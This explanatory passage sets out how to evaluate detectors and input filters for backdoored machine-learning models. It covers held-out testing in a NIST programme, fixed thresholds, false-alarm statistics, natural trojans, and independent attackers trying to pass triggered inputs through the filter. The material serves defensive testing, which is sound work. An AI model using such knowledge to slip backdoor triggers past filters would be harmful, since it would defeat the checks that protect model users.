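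The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe is a useful example, although it mostly tested detectors that judge whole models rather than single inputs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. In one round, several submissions did very well on the released training models but poorly on the withheld ones. A team testing only on its own models could easily have missed that drop in performance.

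The designers of an input filter would give the tester the finished system, with its threshold already set from clean data, before the tester prepared any poisoned inputs. The tester would report the detection rate and attack success at that threshold, not just the AUROC.

The rarer attacks are expected to be, the more clean inputs the tester needs. A filter facing one poisoned input in 1,000 needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and to show this with 95% confidence, the tester must run about 3,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. Some of the clean inputs should come from a later date, another camera or a new group of users, and the tester should keep the threshold unchanged for them. The tester should add triggers to these inputs too.

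Evaluators should also run the filter on a model of the same design without a planted backdoor. Any alarms on that model need a closer look, because Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can leave "natural" trojans. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a trigger. Abad and colleagues also recommend measuring running time, testing on several datasets and repeating each experiment. When they repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

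Someone independent of the designers should try to defeat the filter, knowing its code, its measurements and how it sets the threshold. An attempt should count as a success only if the input passes the filter and still triggers the backdoor. The tester should report the filter's worst result as well as its average. If every attempt fails, the tester should also report the time and computing power spent, because six months of failed attempts is much stronger evidence that the filter is robust than a single afternoon of them.
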